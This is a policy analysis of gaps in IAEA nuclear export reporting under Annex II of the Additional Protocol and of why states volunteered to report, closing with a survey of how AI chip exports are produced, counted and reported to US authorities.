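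These transducers are dual-use items, so Annex II does not require states to report them. Customs data therefore show the Agency some trade that the protocol leaves out. But the data come from what traders tell customs officers, and a seller who hides a shipment from the licensing office can also describe it falsely at the port.

### What the declarations leave out

Many omissions probably have innocent causes. Sevini and colleagues report that states sometimes do not declare parts and components of larger plants because they think it unnecessary. States can also omit components sent to a laboratory or pilot project, rather than a full-scale facility, for the same reason. These small sales can matter a great deal, since a secret enrichment programme is likely to begin with a few machines in a laboratory.

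Officials may also not know that an export has taken place. Kovacic and colleagues found that many countries needed help to identify what they had to declare. The national authority usually knows its research reactor and the fuel inside it, but it may never have dealt with a private company that makes components for a nuclear plant abroad. The US government has developed a questionnaire that helps officials decide whether an activity must be declared. It also teaches officials to search company websites, news reports and scientific papers for firms they have missed. The Agency supplies free software for preparing the declarations.

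Unclear wording in Annex II causes further gaps. For example, Sevini and colleagues think the list should give more detail on equipment for the metal cladding around nuclear fuel. Two governments could read the same entry and disagree about whether to report the same welding machine. If the exporter decides that the machine is not on the list, the Agency receives no declaration, just as it would if a government had deliberately withheld one.

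The importer will not usually fill the gap, because it has to confirm only equipment exports the Agency already knows about. Customs data can substitute for the missing import report, but only where the customs code is precise enough or the price distinctive enough to identify the item.

There is no public figure for how many exports go undeclared. The closest published measure of completeness is the "broader conclusion", the Agency's finding that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful activities. Only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive it. In its statement on the safeguards report for 2025, the EU said the Agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. But the conclusion is about nuclear material, so a state could receive it even after failing to report a pump it had exported.

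### Reports of attempted purchases

Even a complete set of export declarations would cover only sales that went through. It would leave out suspicious enquiries that companies turn down and licences that governments refuse. States and companies can voluntarily share information about attempts to buy goods that may be nuclear-related through the IAEA's Procurement Outreach Programme, according to Sevini and colleagues.

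Suppose a trading company asks a German manufacturer for a flow-forming machine that can make centrifuge rotor tubes. The company will not name the final user, so the manufacturer declines the order. Germany has nothing to declare under the protocol, because nothing was exported and the protocol's export reporting does not cover dual-use items such as this machine. The Agency could still receive the enquiry through the outreach programme, with the trading company's name and address and the specifications it wanted. If manufacturers in two other countries passed on similar enquiries from the same address, analysts would have a lead well before any machine was delivered.

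Sevini, Idinger and colleagues (2014) point out in *States' Reporting of Annex II Exports (AP)* that governments hold other information from licensing nuclear-related exports that could help the Agency evaluate states, if they were willing to volunteer it. Refused licences, which the committee that wrote the protocol had left out, would be an obvious example.

The programme depends on companies recognising suspicious enquiries and being willing to pass them on. A manufacturer that rarely deals with nuclear customers may not find an order from an unfamiliar buyer suspicious, and one that has already accepted an order has a commercial reason not to report it.

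## How the list of reportable items fell out of date

Most safeguards rules define in general terms what a state must report. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers plutonium whatever kind of plant produced it, so a new type of plant does not need a new rule. Annex II of the Additional Protocol instead names specific equipment as it existed in the 1990s, which Goodman and Stern call unusual in safeguards practice. A licensing officer can see fairly precisely from a list what to report, but the list covers only the equipment its drafters chose to include. If nobody updates it, a government can comply fully with the protocol without reporting its companies' exports of newer equipment.

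As of 2023 the Board had never amended Annex II, and Goodman and Stern record that nobody had formally proposed an amendment.

### The last updates

The Board kept the list current at first, when it served only the voluntary scheme. The scheme began with the suppliers' Trigger List of July 1992. In 1994 the suppliers amended the section on uranium enrichment and added plants for uranium conversion, according to the notice the IAEA (1994) circulated in June. Adding conversion plants closed a known gap, because Iraq had built such plants with foreign equipment. The Board adopted the new text for the voluntary scheme in December. In October 1995 the suppliers clarified their definition of nuclear-grade graphite, and the Board adopted the change in March 1996. Each update took about six months from the date of the suppliers' circular and needed only a proposal from the Secretariat and a decision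 by the Board.

In 1997 this list became Annex II. Goodman and Stern say Annex II reproduces the April 1994 version of the Trigger List, while Rosenthal and colleagues say it is identical to the October 1995 version. The footnote in Annex II gives neither date, but describes the list as the one the Board chose in February 1993, as the Board later amended it. The Board's amendment of March 1996 brought in the new graphite definition, so October 1995 is the better date. The two versions seem to differ only on graphite, since the suppliers' cover note in the IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) mentions no other change to the definition of an item.

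### What the suppliers added later

The suppliers' list went through twelve more revisions between 1995 and 2019. Sevini and colleagues identify ten items that the suppliers added and Annex II lacks:

| Added | Item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals | Support the core and guide the control rods |
| 1997 | Heat exchangers | Carry heat away from the reactor coolant |
| 1997 | Neutron detectors | Measure the neutrons in a reactor |
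| 1997 | Complete heavy water upgrade systems | Restore the purity of heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for making uranium tetrachloride | Produce the feed for electromagnetic enrichment |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves | Control the flow of uranium gas in centrifuge plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields | Reduce heat loss from a reactor vessel |
| 2013 | Neutron measurement systems | Monitor nuclear material in reprocessing tanks |
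| 2013 | Solidification or liquefaction stations | Turn uranium gas into a solid or liquid |
| 2013 | Ammonia synthesis converters | Form part of one heavy water process |

Four of the ten date from 1997, so Annex II was already incomplete in the year the Board approved it. The suppliers' 1995 list did not list reactor internals separately because the company that built a reactor normally supplied them, and a separate sale seemed unlikely. In 1997 the suppliers gave them separate entries.

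The entry from 2000 concerns the electromagnetic method that Iraq had used. Annex II covers most of the equipment for that method but not the systems that make its feed material.

Other items are on the list, but their entries are out of date. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew 2022), a study for a research centre in Vienna, examines 38 technologies that the annexes leave out or cover poorly. For example, the entry for reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997. It also does not mention the circulators that do the same job in gas-cooled reactors, so governments might differ on whether to report a circulator as a kind of pump. The section on reprocessing concentrates on the Purex process, which dissolves used fuel in acid, although several countries are developing methods that use electrorefiners instead.

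Mayhew also criticises the exemption for "zero energy" reactors, those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. Reactors that run on thorium produce uranium-233, which can also be used in a weapon, so a limit on plutonium might exempt them. But an explanatory note in the IAEA's 1995 text excludes from the exemption any reactor designed for sustained operation at significant power, however little plutonium it makes, so the gap probably covers only very small reactors.

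### An export with a licence but no report

The valves added in 2007 regulate or shut off the flow of uranium hexafluoride to and from individual centrifuges. Unlike ordinary industrial valves, they must resist corrosion by the gas and work under vacuum. According to Mayhew, a state that wants a centrifuge programme must make or import them.

Suppose Ruritania has declared an enrichment plant with 1,000 centrifuges, each needing three valves, and a German company sells Ruritania 3,000 valves in May 2020. The company needs an export licence because the valves are on the suppliers' list, which governments copy into their own rules. For example, the United States added uranium conversion plants to its licensing rules in 1996 to match the suppliers' guidelines (Federal Register, 1996).

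The German official who prepares the quarterly declaration for the IAEA looks up centrifuge plants in Annex II. The section on auxiliary equipment lists feed and withdrawal systems, header piping, mass spectrometers and frequency changers, but not valves. If Germany exported no listed items that quarter, it correctly sends a declaration marked "Nothing to declare".

Now suppose companies in two other countries each sell Ruritania 3,000 valves as well. Each order fits the declared plant, as in the earlier rotor tube example, but this time the Agency has no reports to add up. Ruritania now has enough valves for 3,000 centrifuges, and if it secretly makes its rotor tubes at home, the exporters will have no rotor sales to report either.

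Annex II does list special shut-off and control valves for two other enrichment methods, gaseous diffusion and aerodynamic separation. Germany would have had to report the sale if the company had made the valves for either method. It would presumably also have had to report the valves if they had left Germany as part of a complete feed system.

### The "simplified" procedure

The negotiators of the protocol expected the lists to need regular changes. Under Article 16.b, an amendment goes through these steps:

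1. The Secretariat or a member state proposes a change.
2. The Board sets up a working group of experts, which any member state can join, whether or not it sits on the Board.
3. The group reports to the Board with recommendations or options.
4. The Board accepts, revises or rejects them.
5. Four months after the Board adopts an amendment, it takes effect in every protocol based on the model.

The last step makes the procedure simple. Without it, the Agency would have to amend well over a hundred protocols one by one, and exporters would have different lists until the last state agreed.

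The working group was a compromise. The Secretariat's first draft would have let the Board change the lists on its own, with immediate effect. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Spain objected that it was not always on the Board and that parliaments might dislike being bound by a body in which their country had no seat. Spain wanted the General Conference to approve changes too. Egypt wanted each state to approve changes for itself, and Finland proposed that a state could opt out within 90 days. Germany warned that individual approval would be cumbersome and would leave states with different obligations.

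In October 1996 Belgium, which also lacked a permanent place on the Board, suggested the open group of experts as a way to avoid an "à la carte" protocol. Every state could take part in the technical discussion, but none would have to ratify the result.

The committee said the group would follow the Board's established practice but did not specify a voting rule. Goodman and Stern expect this practice to mean consensus unless the participants decide otherwise. Under consensus, one government could block an agreed recommendation. The Board could still choose among the options in the group's report, but it would know that the experts had disagreed.

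### Why nobody has used it

Changes to the list under Article 16.b take effect automatically, which is efficient but gives governments a reason to be cautious. A longer list only changed what willing states might report under the voluntary scheme, but under the protocol it creates a legal duty within four months, and a government may first have to change its regulations and train its officials. Sevini and colleagues think that fear of having to change legal instruments could explain some of the resistance to updating the list.

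They also write that the Secretariat and member states would each prefer the other to propose an amendment, and meanwhile the backlog grows. The Board could adopt the 1996 graphite change as a single technical correction, but an update now would involve at least ten new items and many revised definitions. Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that if the amendment procedure goes unused for long enough, using it will itself become a political act.

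The one serious attempt to update the annexes took place in Committee 25, an advisory committee that the Board set up in 2005 with a two-year mandate to look for ways to strengthen safeguards further. In 2006 the Secretariat told the committee that a review of both annexes would be useful. It suggested that the committee recommend a working group to the Board, and later added that the annexes might be expanded to include more activities and items. The committee met six times and considered a wide range of other proposals, but did not agree on any recommendations.

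Mayhew argues that the committee failed because it was political from the outset. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that governments object to reporting valves or heat exchangers. The Secretariat had asked the committee to support a review, not to approve particular items, and that request failed along with every other proposal before the committee.

### Copying the current suppliers' list

Updating Annex II to match the current Trigger List would be the easiest change to prepare. Sevini and colleagues call it "relatively low-hanging fruit". Supplier governments already license these items, so they have records of the sales. The update would also mean that exporters no longer need to work with two versions of the same list.

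The politics are harder, because copying the whole Trigger List into Annex II could revive developing countries' 1993 objection to rules written by the suppliers. Mayhew argues that Annex II has been independent of the Trigger List since 1997 and need not match it. The lists also serve different purposes, since the suppliers' list sets out which exports to control, while the Agency needs information that helps it understand a state's nuclear programme. Information about some controlled items may add little to that understanding. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and Mayhew suggests that experts might now decide to remove it from Annex II.

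Copying the suppliers' list would also work only until they next revised it. An automatic link would keep the two lists the same, but the Board refused one in 1993, when reporting was only voluntary.

### Adding dual-use items

A more ambitious amendment would cover some dual-use goods, such as the flow-forming machines that can make rotor tubes. The protocol allows this because the committee that negotiated it rejected proposals to limit the title of Annex II to items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The Board can therefore add other goods if reports about them would help safeguards. Sevini and colleagues suggest drawing on the suppliers' separate dual-use list, and perhaps adding goods useful for building a nuclear weapon itself.

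Iraq's purchases had shown why such reports could matter, but most buyers of dual-use goods have no connection with nuclear work. The Agency would have to sort through many innocent sales, and importing governments might have to answer questions about ordinary factories.

During the 1997 negotiations, Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA official, offered a way to choose among such items. According to Mayhew, Hooper separated signs that prove a process for making nuclear material is present from signs that only suggest it. Beryllium only suggests such a process, because other materials can do the same job in a reactor. Tritium is stronger evidence, because its existence shows that there is nuclear material somewhere. This test might justify a short list of dual-use items, but it would not justify copying the suppliers' whole dual-use list. The negotiators could not agree even on tritium, which had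 one of the best cases for inclusion.

### Starting with informal talks

Sevini and colleagues would leave Article 16.b until near the end. The Secretariat would first hold informal technical talks with a few countries, mainly those that have the technology. It would gradually bring in others, then brief all interested members to gauge support. The Board would create the formal working group only if support was wide. At the launch of Mayhew's study, the consultant James Casterton also wanted to begin with technical experts, and thought a review worthwhile even if it changed nothing, according to VCDNP's *Virtual Report Rollout* (2022).

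This approach would avoid the main mistake of Committee 25, which took up the annexes in a political forum alongside many other disputes. The Secretariat could also use the talks to explain what it is missing, since governments are currently being asked to accept new work without a clear account of what the Agency would gain.

Starting with the technology holders is a weakness. If they settle most of the details among themselves, other governments may think the later meetings are only for approving a finished text. The process also doesn't oblige anyone to reach a decision, and serious opposition at any stage could end it, as it could in a formal working group.

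### Reviving the voluntary scheme

Goodman and Stern propose starting with the voluntary scheme, which would avoid Article 16.b at first. The scheme still exists and has its own list, which the Board can change without a working group of experts. The Board could add the valves and other missing items to that list, and willing suppliers could start reporting them. If the reports proved useful, the Board would have a stronger case for amending Annex II. Goodman and Stern cite a precedent from 1992, when some states got round resistance to a universal duty by offering to report voluntarily.

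The Board would still have to approve the new list, so governments that dislike the suppliers' choices could object again. But they would find this harder to justify, since they would be blocking reports that other states wanted to give rather than protecting themselves from a new duty.

A bigger doubt is whether states would take part. Few of the scheme's 35 member states were sending reports in 2022, and lengthening the list would not by itself get the rest to report. Buyers would also have no duty to confirm receipt of items outside Annex II. Governments might even treat the voluntary reports as a reason to delay the binding amendment.

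The reports could still be valuable if the main exporters of centrifuge equipment took part. In the Ruritanian example, the Agency would need only three voluntary reports to see that the country had bought three times as many valves as its declared plant needed. The three exporting governments could send the information without waiting for the Board, although an agreed list would help them describe the same goods the same way.

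## Why states volunteered

Governments agreed to report nuclear exports in the letters of 1974, the Voluntary Reporting Scheme of 1993 and the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Whether exporters would volunteer again depends partly on why they did so then.

There are six plausible explanations, and several may be true of the same decision.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
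|---|---|---|
| Reporting cost little, because governments already held licensing records | States agree to report what they license and resist reporting the rest | States volunteer reports that need new laws or new data |
| It answered the complaint that safeguards burdened only non-nuclear-weapon states | Those states demand equal treatment and the nuclear-weapon states respond | Nuclear-weapon states volunteer when nobody is complaining |
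| It helped catch other states that cheated | The reports cover the trade that the Agency most needs to check | The reports are of little use to the Agency |
| It kept commercial rivals under the same rules | Exporters join together or wait for their rivals | Exporters volunteer while a major rival stays out |
| A crisis raised the cost of refusing | Governments drop their objections soon after a crisis | The plan is older than the crisis, or the objections outlast it |
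| A voluntary scheme headed off a stricter one | Opponents of a stricter plan offer a voluntary scheme instead | The offer is older than the stricter plan |

Much of the evidence comes from speeches, and the reason a diplomat gives is not always the government's motive. A diplomat who wants to protect a company at home can argue that a measure is too expensive or goes beyond existing agreements. When Canada asked in September 1992 for a system that encouraged every member to join, it may have wanted complete data, or it may have wanted to protect Canadian exporters whose rivals did not report.

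Internal papers are usually better evidence of why states volunteered than statements to other governments, because officials did not write them to persuade those governments. States' conduct can also help test an explanation, especially one that predicts something specific, such as which exporters would join.

### The letters of July 1974

The only known reason for the 1974 letters is the one the three governments gave, which the IAEA summarises as a wish to assist its safeguards activities. The terms of the promise fit that reason, because they mainly cover the trade in which transit matching works. A mere gesture would not have required the governments to choose the shipments so carefully.

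India's nuclear test in May 1974, less than eight weeks before the letters, is an obvious possible cause of them. On 23 May the White House ordered a review of American policy. The Under Secretaries Committee, a panel of senior officials under the National Security Council, responded with a secret paper. It recommended agreeing on common export policies with other suppliers, putting the Zangger Committee's Trigger List into effect that summer, and finishing the talks on inspections in the United States by the end of the year.

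*Discussion Paper on U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (Kahan and Van Doren, 1974), written by two American officials, covers both export controls and India's nuclear test. It is dated 11 July, the day the letters reached the IAEA. Officials in Washington were therefore thinking about the two subjects together, but that does not show that the test prompted the letters. The published text never mentions reporting exports to the IAEA. However, it omits three annexes, including one on limiting other countries' technical capabilities, and these could have contained such a proposal.

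There is also reason to doubt the link, because suppliers had begun cooperating before the test. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered a programme of diplomatic steps with other supplier states. American and Soviet officials were already discussing which exports should require safeguards, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), a summary of a British government file labelled 1973. The Soviet side presented its own list of items and said it might later meet other exporters as a group.

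Reporting would also have been an odd response to what India had done. India took its plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards. The Agency would not have learned about plutonium that India produced at home in such a reactor by matching shipping reports. The Under Secretaries Committee called CIRUS "an early aberration", since virtually everything else suppliers had sold to non-nuclear-weapon states was under safeguards.

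American officials were certainly aware of the complaint about unequal burdens. In 1967, President Johnson had offered to open civil plants in the United States to inspection. Burk (2004), a senior State Department official, told the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol* that this offer was critical to winning countries such as Germany and Japan over to the Treaty. Neither country had ratified it by the summer of 1974, and India's test had given opponents in both countries a new argument. The Under Secretaries Committee wanted to complete the American offer quickly to show good faith and reduce concerns about "discrimination".

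That is good evidence of motive because it comes from a secret paper, but it concerns inspections rather than export letters. The letters could have served the same purpose with much less work, although the committee did not make that connection. The explanation fits France and China less well. Neither had joined the Treaty when it made its promise, so neither was defending the Treaty to reluctant members.

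Commercial rivalry explains little about why the three governments sent the letters. The committee worried that "loose controls" could become "a competitive factor", and it regarded France as a lax exporter. But the three governments went ahead without France, which did not promise to report until 1984. Reporting to the Agency also would not have stopped a French company from offering a buyer easier terms.

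Washington dealt with that problem through common conditions of sale. It wanted a follow-on to the Zangger Committee's arrangements because the Committee's link to the Treaty put off France, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 14-15 from FCO 66751* (2023). The State Department planned a conference of nuclear industrial states after Britain and Canada initiated consultations with it. By October 1974 officials were preparing a five-point proposal for Moscow, according to the State Department's *Talks on Reactor Safeguards and Related Matters with the Soviets* (1974). The proposal included safeguards on nuclear supplies and special restraint in selling enrichment technology. Unlike export reports, these measures would have limited what a rival could offer.

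Reporting was probably easy for all three governments. The Soviet state owned its nuclear exporters, and the American government licensed those in the United States. Today the American reports begin with notices that selected licence holders must send to their regulator, the NRC. This ease explains why the governments could promise to report, but not why they did so when they did, since reporting would have been just as easy a year earlier. There is also no sign that anyone had proposed a stricter reporting system for the nuclear-weapon states in 1974 that the governments might have wanted to head off.

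### The scheme of February 1993

The crisis is much easier to identify in 1993. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the discoveries in Iraq, together with the Agency's experience in North Korea and South Africa, provided the political impetus for stronger safeguards. Iraq's defeat also left it unable to influence the Agency's deliberations. In the same month that the Board endorsed the scheme, it was "stunned to silence" by American satellite images that appeared to show North Korea had hidden waste from making plutonium.

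The Secretariat presented the strictest plan in January 1992, soon after the discoveries in Iraq, so that plan should have gained the most if the crisis alone had moved governments. They agreed that safeguards needed repair, but they cut the plan down over the following year. Iraq put export reporting on the Board's agenda and made a flat refusal awkward, but it did not persuade governments to accept whatever the Secretariat proposed.

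The burden of reporting better explains which measures survived. The scheme kept reporting on equipment exports, which supplier governments already licensed, and left out equipment production. Before the Board decided, Hans Blix told it that most of the major supplier states were willing to provide significant parts of the information, so the Board was largely endorsing what suppliers had already agreed to give.

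Ease of reporting does not fully explain why states volunteered, since the European Community had to amend a regulation before it could report in full. That took real effort for a voluntary scheme, though it was modest compared with surveying every factory that made nuclear equipment.

The demand for equal treatment also led France, Britain and the United States to agree to report their transfers of nuclear material, after Blix widened his proposal to include the nuclear-weapon states. This was an easy concession because, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, the nuclear-weapon states did not have to worry about how stricter safeguards would affect their own industries, and they tended to favour the most stringent measures.

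The twelve Community governments announced their support for a universal system of export and import reports in 1991, before the Secretariat presented its plan, so the idea of reporting did not begin as a defence against that plan. The plan may have encouraged them to attach conditions to their November 1992 offer, which could have been an attempt to head off a stricter scheme. They offered to report only exports and asked the Agency not to verify their equipment reports routinely.

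A less calculating explanation for the narrower offer is that a promise to report exports may simply have been what all twelve could accept. *Preventing Nuclear Proliferation*, Schaper's study of German policy, observes that common European positions normally settle at the lowest common denominator because they have to satisfy both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

Acting together also meant that no Community exporter had to report while its neighbours did not. This is only weak evidence for the explanation based on commercial rivals, because Community governments often acted together on matters unrelated to trade.

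### The protocol of 1997 and the call to Chancellor Kohl

The commercial objections were strongest during the negotiation of the Additional Protocol, which would subject private factories to questions and sometimes inspections. According to Hirsch, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft and pointed out that it would not apply to the United States. Their companies feared having to reveal business secrets and bear costs that American competitors would avoid.

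President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to "apply the new measures as fully as possible in our country", within the limits of the Treaty. Hirsch reads this as a signal that the United States would not put other states at a commercial disadvantage. Burk gave the Senate the same explanation in 2004, adding that several close allies had relied on the American pledge to persuade their own legislatures. She was asking the Senate to approve the American protocol, so she had a reason to emphasize its importance to other countries. But Hirsch also reports that the allies had objected to being put at a commercial disadvantage.

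Clinton also applied pressure. In a 1998 conference paper quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, the researcher Oliver Meier wrote that Germany at first tried to prevent the reform by "dragging its feet" and opposed some of the measures. According to Meier, Germany changed its position only after Clinton personally called Chancellor Helmut Kohl, and the political leadership then overruled the economic criticisms.

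If Meier is right, Germany agreed because its leaders decided that good relations with Washington, or the purpose of the protocol itself, mattered more than the burden of complying and the objections of German companies. But Meier mentions the call only in passing, and the quotation does not include what Clinton told Kohl. Clinton may have threatened consequences, offered reassurance about American companies, or done both.

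Other evidence makes the German reluctance credible. Schaper writes that Germany had long resented the unequal treatment built into the nuclear regime, largely because of the nuclear industry's real or perceived competitive disadvantages. In 1993 Germany worried that a larger role would make the Agency look like an "international police force". Yet in 1992 it had insisted that Blix could use any information he had, whatever its source, when deciding whether to request a special inspection. Germany seems to have been happier for the Agency to learn more about suspicious countries than to inspect more in Germany.

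Kohl may have found it easier to overrule the industry on a foreign policy decision because the industry had little public support. According to *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the anti-nuclear movement grew so strong in the 1980s and 1990s that support for nuclear energy and nuclear exports faded.

The American promise left companies in the two countries with unequal burdens. Burk told the Senate that the United States had offered more than 250 civil facilities for inspection under its earlier agreement, but that inspectors had visited only 17 of them in over twenty years, and never more than five in one year. A non-nuclear-weapon state would have had to accept inspections at all of them. Burk described inspections in the United States as mainly symbolic. The American protocol also had an exception for national security.

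If German and Japanese companies had cared only about the cost of inspections, such an offer should not have satisfied them. Either their governments also cared about the principle of equal treatment, or they needed an answer for critics at home. The fairness and commercial explanations are hard to separate, because companies could appeal to fairness and governments could point to commercial harm.

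Governments with large nuclear industries also hoped for fewer routine inspections in return. In 1993 the Agency's advisory group of safeguards experts suggested that better methods of finding secret plants could allow the Agency to inspect declared ones less often. For an operator inspected several times a year, this could have offset some of the extra paperwork. The idea was still under discussion 17 years later, when Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010.

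Export reports were never the main problem for the reluctant governments. Germany told the committee to accept the list of reportable exports as it stood, and the Community already had a voluntary arrangement for reporting them. The call to Kohl therefore helps explain how the protocol as a whole passed, but it does little to explain why exporters were willing to report their sales. A better explanation is that reporting put little burden on them and they wanted to catch cheats. Burk argued that if exporters and importers both had to report, deceiving the Agency would take "air-tight connivance" between officials in the two countries. This overstates the protection, since an importing state has to confirm a sale only if the Agency asks about it.

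### What the Brookhaven historians concluded

Rosenthal and colleagues give several reasons why the Board approved the protocol in 1997. They say American leadership was essential, with support from the top of the government. They also credit Blix's persistence, the Secretariat's technical work, and the willingness of states worried about their industries to find common ground with states that wanted a stronger Agency. They believe the Board could not have approved the protocol unless the nuclear-weapon states had agreed to accept parts of it.

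The outside events cited include Iraq and North Korea, but also some good news. South Africa joined the Treaty in 1991, France and China joined in 1992, and Argentina and Brazil were setting up a system of mutual inspections. Governments were strengthening a regime that was gaining members, which may have made the effort seem more worthwhile than it had in 1974.

The list supports most of the explanations without ranking them. It comes from historians at American government laboratories, funded by the US Department of Energy, so the prominence it gives to American leadership calls for some caution, though Meier's account of the call to Kohl provides some independent support for it. Washington did not get everything it wanted, however. It had strongly supported reports on dual-use equipment, but the Secretariat dropped them before the formal negotiation began.

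### Why the promise came before the duty

In both 1974 and 1993, some governments reported voluntarily before reporting became binding. A government can usually make a political promise to report without asking its parliament, and it can find out how much work the reports involve before it accepts a legal duty. States that are ready can also begin while others are still arguing.

The voluntary scheme also gave the committee a ready-made list for Annex II, which settled a question that could otherwise have delayed the protocol.

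Voluntary reporting came before the binding duty but may not have caused it. The Secretariat had asked for a protocol in January 1992, before the voluntary scheme existed, and the wider effort to find undeclared nuclear work might have produced a reporting duty anyway. Likewise, the American duty to report nuclear material was part of a safeguards agreement that Washington had been planning since 1967. Two examples from a single field also cannot show how often voluntary schemes elsewhere lapse without becoming binding.

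Starting with what governments would volunteer also had a drawback. Rosenthal and colleagues find that the Additional Protocol kept the limits agreed in 1993 with only a few changes. The concessions that made it easy for exporters to volunteer, such as the absence of routine checks, therefore became part of the binding system in 1997.

### States with nothing to export

These explanations mostly concern supplier states. A simple calculation shows why other states have less reason to volunteer. Let *c* be what reporting costs a government, including any sales it loses. Let *p* be the extra chance that its reports will expose a secret weapons programme, and *v* what that exposure would be worth to the government. Reporting is then worthwhile, even if nobody else does it, when

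*p* × *v* > *c*

For the United States in 1974, *c* was small and *v* was very large. The Under Secretaries Committee believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would increase the risk of nuclear war and weaken American influence. The United States was also a leading supplier, so its reports covered a large share of the trade and *p* was higher than for a minor exporter.

For a state that exports no nuclear goods, *p* is zero. It would have nothing to declare, so its reports could not expose anyone. If other countries' reports exposed a neighbour's secret programme, it would benefit whether or not it had joined the scheme. Joining would take very little effort, but even that would outweigh what the state gained by joining.

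Such a state might even see the arrangement as a disadvantage, because as a buyer it would appear in other countries' reports and might have to answer the Agency's questions. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, many developing countries had little direct interest in stronger safeguards and feared that the effort would reduce the technical help they received from the Agency. This gave them a reason for caution unrelated to hiding a weapons programme.

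The calculation leaves out political reasons for joining, such as pleasing an ally or showing support for the Treaty. These must have mattered for the Additional Protocol, since many states with little or no nuclear industry accepted it. Still, most of the states that had not adopted a protocol by March 2009 had little to declare. Rosenthal and colleagues count 85 of the Treaty's 186 non-nuclear-weapon states with protocols at that date, and only six of the other 101 had more than one nuclear facility.

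This pattern may exist because states with little nuclear activity saw little benefit in joining, but it could have other causes. A small government may support the protocol but lack the officials to bring it into force. The protocol also covers much more than exports, including inspections, so a state's decision whether to join is only indirect evidence of its view of export reporting.

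## What is reported about AI chip exports today

American companies design most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and servers built with them often ship from Taiwan or Mexico. A chip can therefore reach a buyer in Malaysia without passing through the United States. American export rules still apply to the sale, and they account for most of the reporting described here.

### Who makes and ships the chips

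Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, is the main source on the industry's structure. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) covers design and manufacture, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds detail on memory and packaging. Tom's Hardware covers the last step, naming the three Taiwanese companies that build most AI servers.

| Step | Main companies | Where | How concentrated |
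|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China | Nvidia had about half of all units and over 66% of computing power by late 2025 |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced type |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Mainly Taiwan | Nearly all leading AI chips; Huawei uses a separate chain |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three companies make most of it |
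| Packaging of chip and memory | TSMC | Mainly Taiwan | Four American designers take 80–85% of the output |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, with growing capacity in Mexico and the United States | Three companies build most AI servers |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several sales channels for Nvidia's chips after assembly. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Other chips go through a handful of large distributors, which usually sell to a much looser network of small resellers around the world. A government could get a nearly complete production count from TSMC alone, but it may never have heard of the reseller that makes the final sale.

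Memory makers could supply a second count of AI chip production. Four American chip designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, so deliveries of that memory closely follow AI chip production. Advanced wafers are a poorer guide to production because the same four companies used only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products.

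If the supplier state is the one the goods leave from, Taiwan is the supplier of a server that Foxconn builds there, even though the chips inside are Nvidia's. Mexico is a supplier too. According to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, Taiwan provided 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico provided 34.5%.

### How many chips there are

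The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Because chips differ so much in power, researchers usually count in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ those of an Nvidia H100)

AI chips can be counted in H100-equivalents, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's chips alone at about 800,000, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026.

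Since 2022, 72% of all AI computing power sold has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If Taiwan reported every AI chip it exported, most of the entries would therefore be for chips going to American data centres, some of them through an assembly plant in Mexico.

These figures come from company earnings, analysts, press reports and customs data. Chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales, and the top of most of Epoch AI's ranges is about twice the bottom.

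### What exporters tell the American government

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. It learns about them in four main ways:

- A company that needs a licence applies before the sale and states the quantity and the end user.
- Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see the filing, but the public can't.
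- Foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.
- Since November 2026, exporters have had to report certain sales to American-owned buyers in five countries.

Only the twice-yearly reports show what a buyer still has. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings add up what companies have shipped. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The electronic filings cover only goods leaving American territory, so they omit a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

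The rules have changed often. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license sales of some chips to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The bureau now considers applications for these sales case by case. Under the rule, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that the sale will not divert factory capacity from them, and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance. For these sales, a chip exporter must provide much more information than a nuclear exporter gives the IAEA, though much of it concerns American supply rather than what the buyer will do.

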